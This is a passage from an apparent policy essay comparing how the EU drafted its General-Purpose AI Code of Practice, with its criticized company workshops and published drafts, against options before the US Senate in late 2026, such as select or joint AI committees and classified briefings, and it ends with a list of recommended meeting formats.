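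When a private session comes before a public hearing, the hearing can become a performance of what people have already settled, as happened in the Norwegian municipalities. An important witness may also skip the hearing, as Sam Altman did in September 2026. Committees can subpoena such a witness if they are willing to. Democrats will control both chambers, and with them the subpoena power, from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

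### The EU's code of practice

The European Union tried several of these devices at once in 2024 and 2025, when it drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators had added these models to the EU's AI Act late in the negotiations and left the companies' duties rather vague. Formal standard-setting would have taken too long, so the Act provided for a code to fill in the detail. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

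The European Commission's AI Office ran the process for drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so an executive body was writing guidance, not a legislature writing law. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Thirteen outside experts led the drafting (Euronews, 2025). They chaired or vice-chaired four working groups, and the AI Office chose them for expertise and independence, with attention to geography and gender (Lacourt).

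The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes rounds in which the chairs published a draft, discussed it online with each working group, and took written comments for two weeks before starting on the next draft. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025.

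Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs in each round, because they would have to follow the code. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule. In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary, the full body of participants. This combination is sensible on paper, because the chairs could hear frankly about engineering problems, the other participants would learn the substance, and anyone could read the next draft.

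Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the process was worse in practice. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the process with a similar group, LobbyControl, using interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Its sources said the minutes of the company workshops never reached the other participants. In the working groups, people had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where others voted on them, and the AI Office usually took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments.

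The Commission says participants could give verbal feedback and ask the chairs questions. Both accounts may be right if only those with a speaking slot could talk. The Observatory reports that the deadline to request a slot sometimes passed before the draft was released.

Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) sets out the council's objections. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft of the code. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends free expression, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

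Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered the companies that build models. Google was right about the numbers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those on the reported invitation list for the workshops, which implies about thirty companies, whereas the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. But a place in a small workshop with the chairs was worth far more than a place in an online meeting where participants voted on one another's questions. Comparing headcounts, as critics did with the AI Insight Forums, is useful only when everyone attends the same meetings.

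It is less clear that the workshops changed the text. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks companies must assess to those they might consider, a change Google and Microsoft had both requested in identical wording. It also reduced a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems to making "reasonable efforts" to get information. But the two companies made their requests in papers to national governments, so they were not relying on the workshops. The Trump administration was also pressing the Commission to loosen its rules, and the Commission already wanted to deregulate. The companies could well have won these changes without the workshops.

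In March 2025, some members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that drafts of the EU AI Code of Practice were reinterpreting a law Parliament had agreed, which they called a "dangerous, undemocratic move" (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). In June, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage.

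Euronews reported that the campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultants helping the AI Office. One of the three firms, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, but that it would be important to know whether the consultants had declared them. The Commission had asked bidders about conflicts when it awarded the contract, but outsiders could not see the answers, so the public could not tell whether these ties had been declared.

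Reporters Without Borders walked out. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that staying let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline, and Meta refused to sign it.

Publishing the drafts worked best of these measures. Critics could point to the exact clauses that had weakened between December and March. Nobody could do this for the AI Insight Forums, because the public saw nothing between the guests' statements and the finished roadmap. The measures that failed were those that relied on the organisers to send something out afterwards, such as the minutes and the list of participants.

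### The choice before the Senate

American senators faced a similar design problem after the November 2026 elections. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly. John Hickenlooper's letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) suggests a select committee, which the Senate sets up for a particular subject.

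Two colleagues had already asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September. Ruben Gallego's plan is in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar call from Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. Giella reports that Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with the House. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also prefers a joint committee, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*.

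| Proposal | What it would do | Position on openness |
|---|---|---|
| Hickenlooper's select committee | Help the Senate keep pace with AI, alongside existing committees | Promises a "constant spotlight" but is silent on open or closed meetings |
| Gallego's select committee | Use subpoenas and produce recommendations for legislation, with both parties sharing the leadership | Requires hearings |
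| Van Hollen's joint committee | Develop bipartisan bills and hear a range of experts | None reported |
| Center for American Progress's joint select committee | Act on the danger of AI that automates AI research | None in its summary |
| Schumer's classified briefing | Have officials brief all senators on AI testing, exports to China and cyberattacks | Closed |

Not specifying whether meetings will be open matters less for a Senate committee than it would for another set of forums, because the Senate's rules on closing meetings would apply to the committee. A joint committee would depend more on the resolution that created it, so its sponsors would be wise to include similar rules in that resolution.

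Select committees can work in public. When the House's committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI in June 2025, sixteen members attended and a reporter transcribed it verbatim (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025)). The hearing's full title ended with "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which suggests the committee had reached that conclusion before anyone testified.

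Hickenlooper's plan carries a similar risk. He writes that the spotlight would position Democrats "as the party Americans trust", which gives members a motive to grandstand. Gallego's insistence on shared leadership partly guards against this.

On 14 September, Schumer asked for a classified Senate briefing on how the administration tests powerful AI models before release, and complained that it had not made its framework public, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). No date for the briefing had been set when he asked. A classified briefing would inform senators but not the public. A published framework with a classified annex would inform both, at least about testing and the defence of hospitals and power grids.

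Instead of any of these, Congress could leave AI to its existing committees. Schumer's office favours this in practice, since it has been preparing an agenda with the incoming chairs. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published her own principles on 7 October, which include a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

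The main objection to a new committee is that it could repeat the forums' mistake of separating the people who learn about the technology from those who write the bills. Most select committees cannot send legislation to the floor, and Gallego's would produce recommendations, much as the forums' hosts did. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley avoided this separation in 2023 by writing a framework from their own hearings. A new committee would also need members, staff and rules, whereas the Commerce Committee could hold a hearing in January.

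Van Hollen answers that AI affects the work of every standing committee, so none of them sees the whole subject. He has a point, since about a dozen committees divided up the roadmap in 2024 and passed very little of it. He also wants to strengthen the existing committees, so he is not really asking senators to choose between them and a new one. Putting the chairs of the main standing committees on the new committee would address much of the objection.

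These committees would have no technical experts of their own unless Congress paid for them. Van Hollen supports bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, as does Moran (2026) in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. If the office published its studies, senators would depend less on the people they invite to private sessions and public hearings.

### Which format for which purpose

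- Trade secrets and security flaws belong in a closed committee hearing, where senators must vote to shut the doors and can put witnesses under oath. They should hear one company at a time, with an independent tester in the room to question it. The committee can publish a summary once the company has fixed the flaw.
- For technical teaching, the lecture can go online and the questions can stay private, since inexperienced members ask more when nobody is recording. The lecture should be public because teaching is seldom neutral. Mike Rounds said the closed briefings of summer 2023 were meant to make senators comfortable with AI, which was "not something that we should be afraid of" (Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*). Several of the experts at the eighth forum would have disputed that.
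- Contested claims need a public hearing with opponents on the same panel, their financial interests on the record and enough time for follow-up questions. For forecasts, the chair should collect each expert's probability in writing before any of them hears the others, then publish all the answers together.
- Bargaining over text can stay private among the members, provided they publish drafts along the way, as the EU did. They should also leave several weeks between the final text and the vote. The House had five days for the 21st Century Cures Act.
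- Public justification calls for an open hearing on the bill and a written report that explains which stricter and weaker versions the committee rejected, and why.
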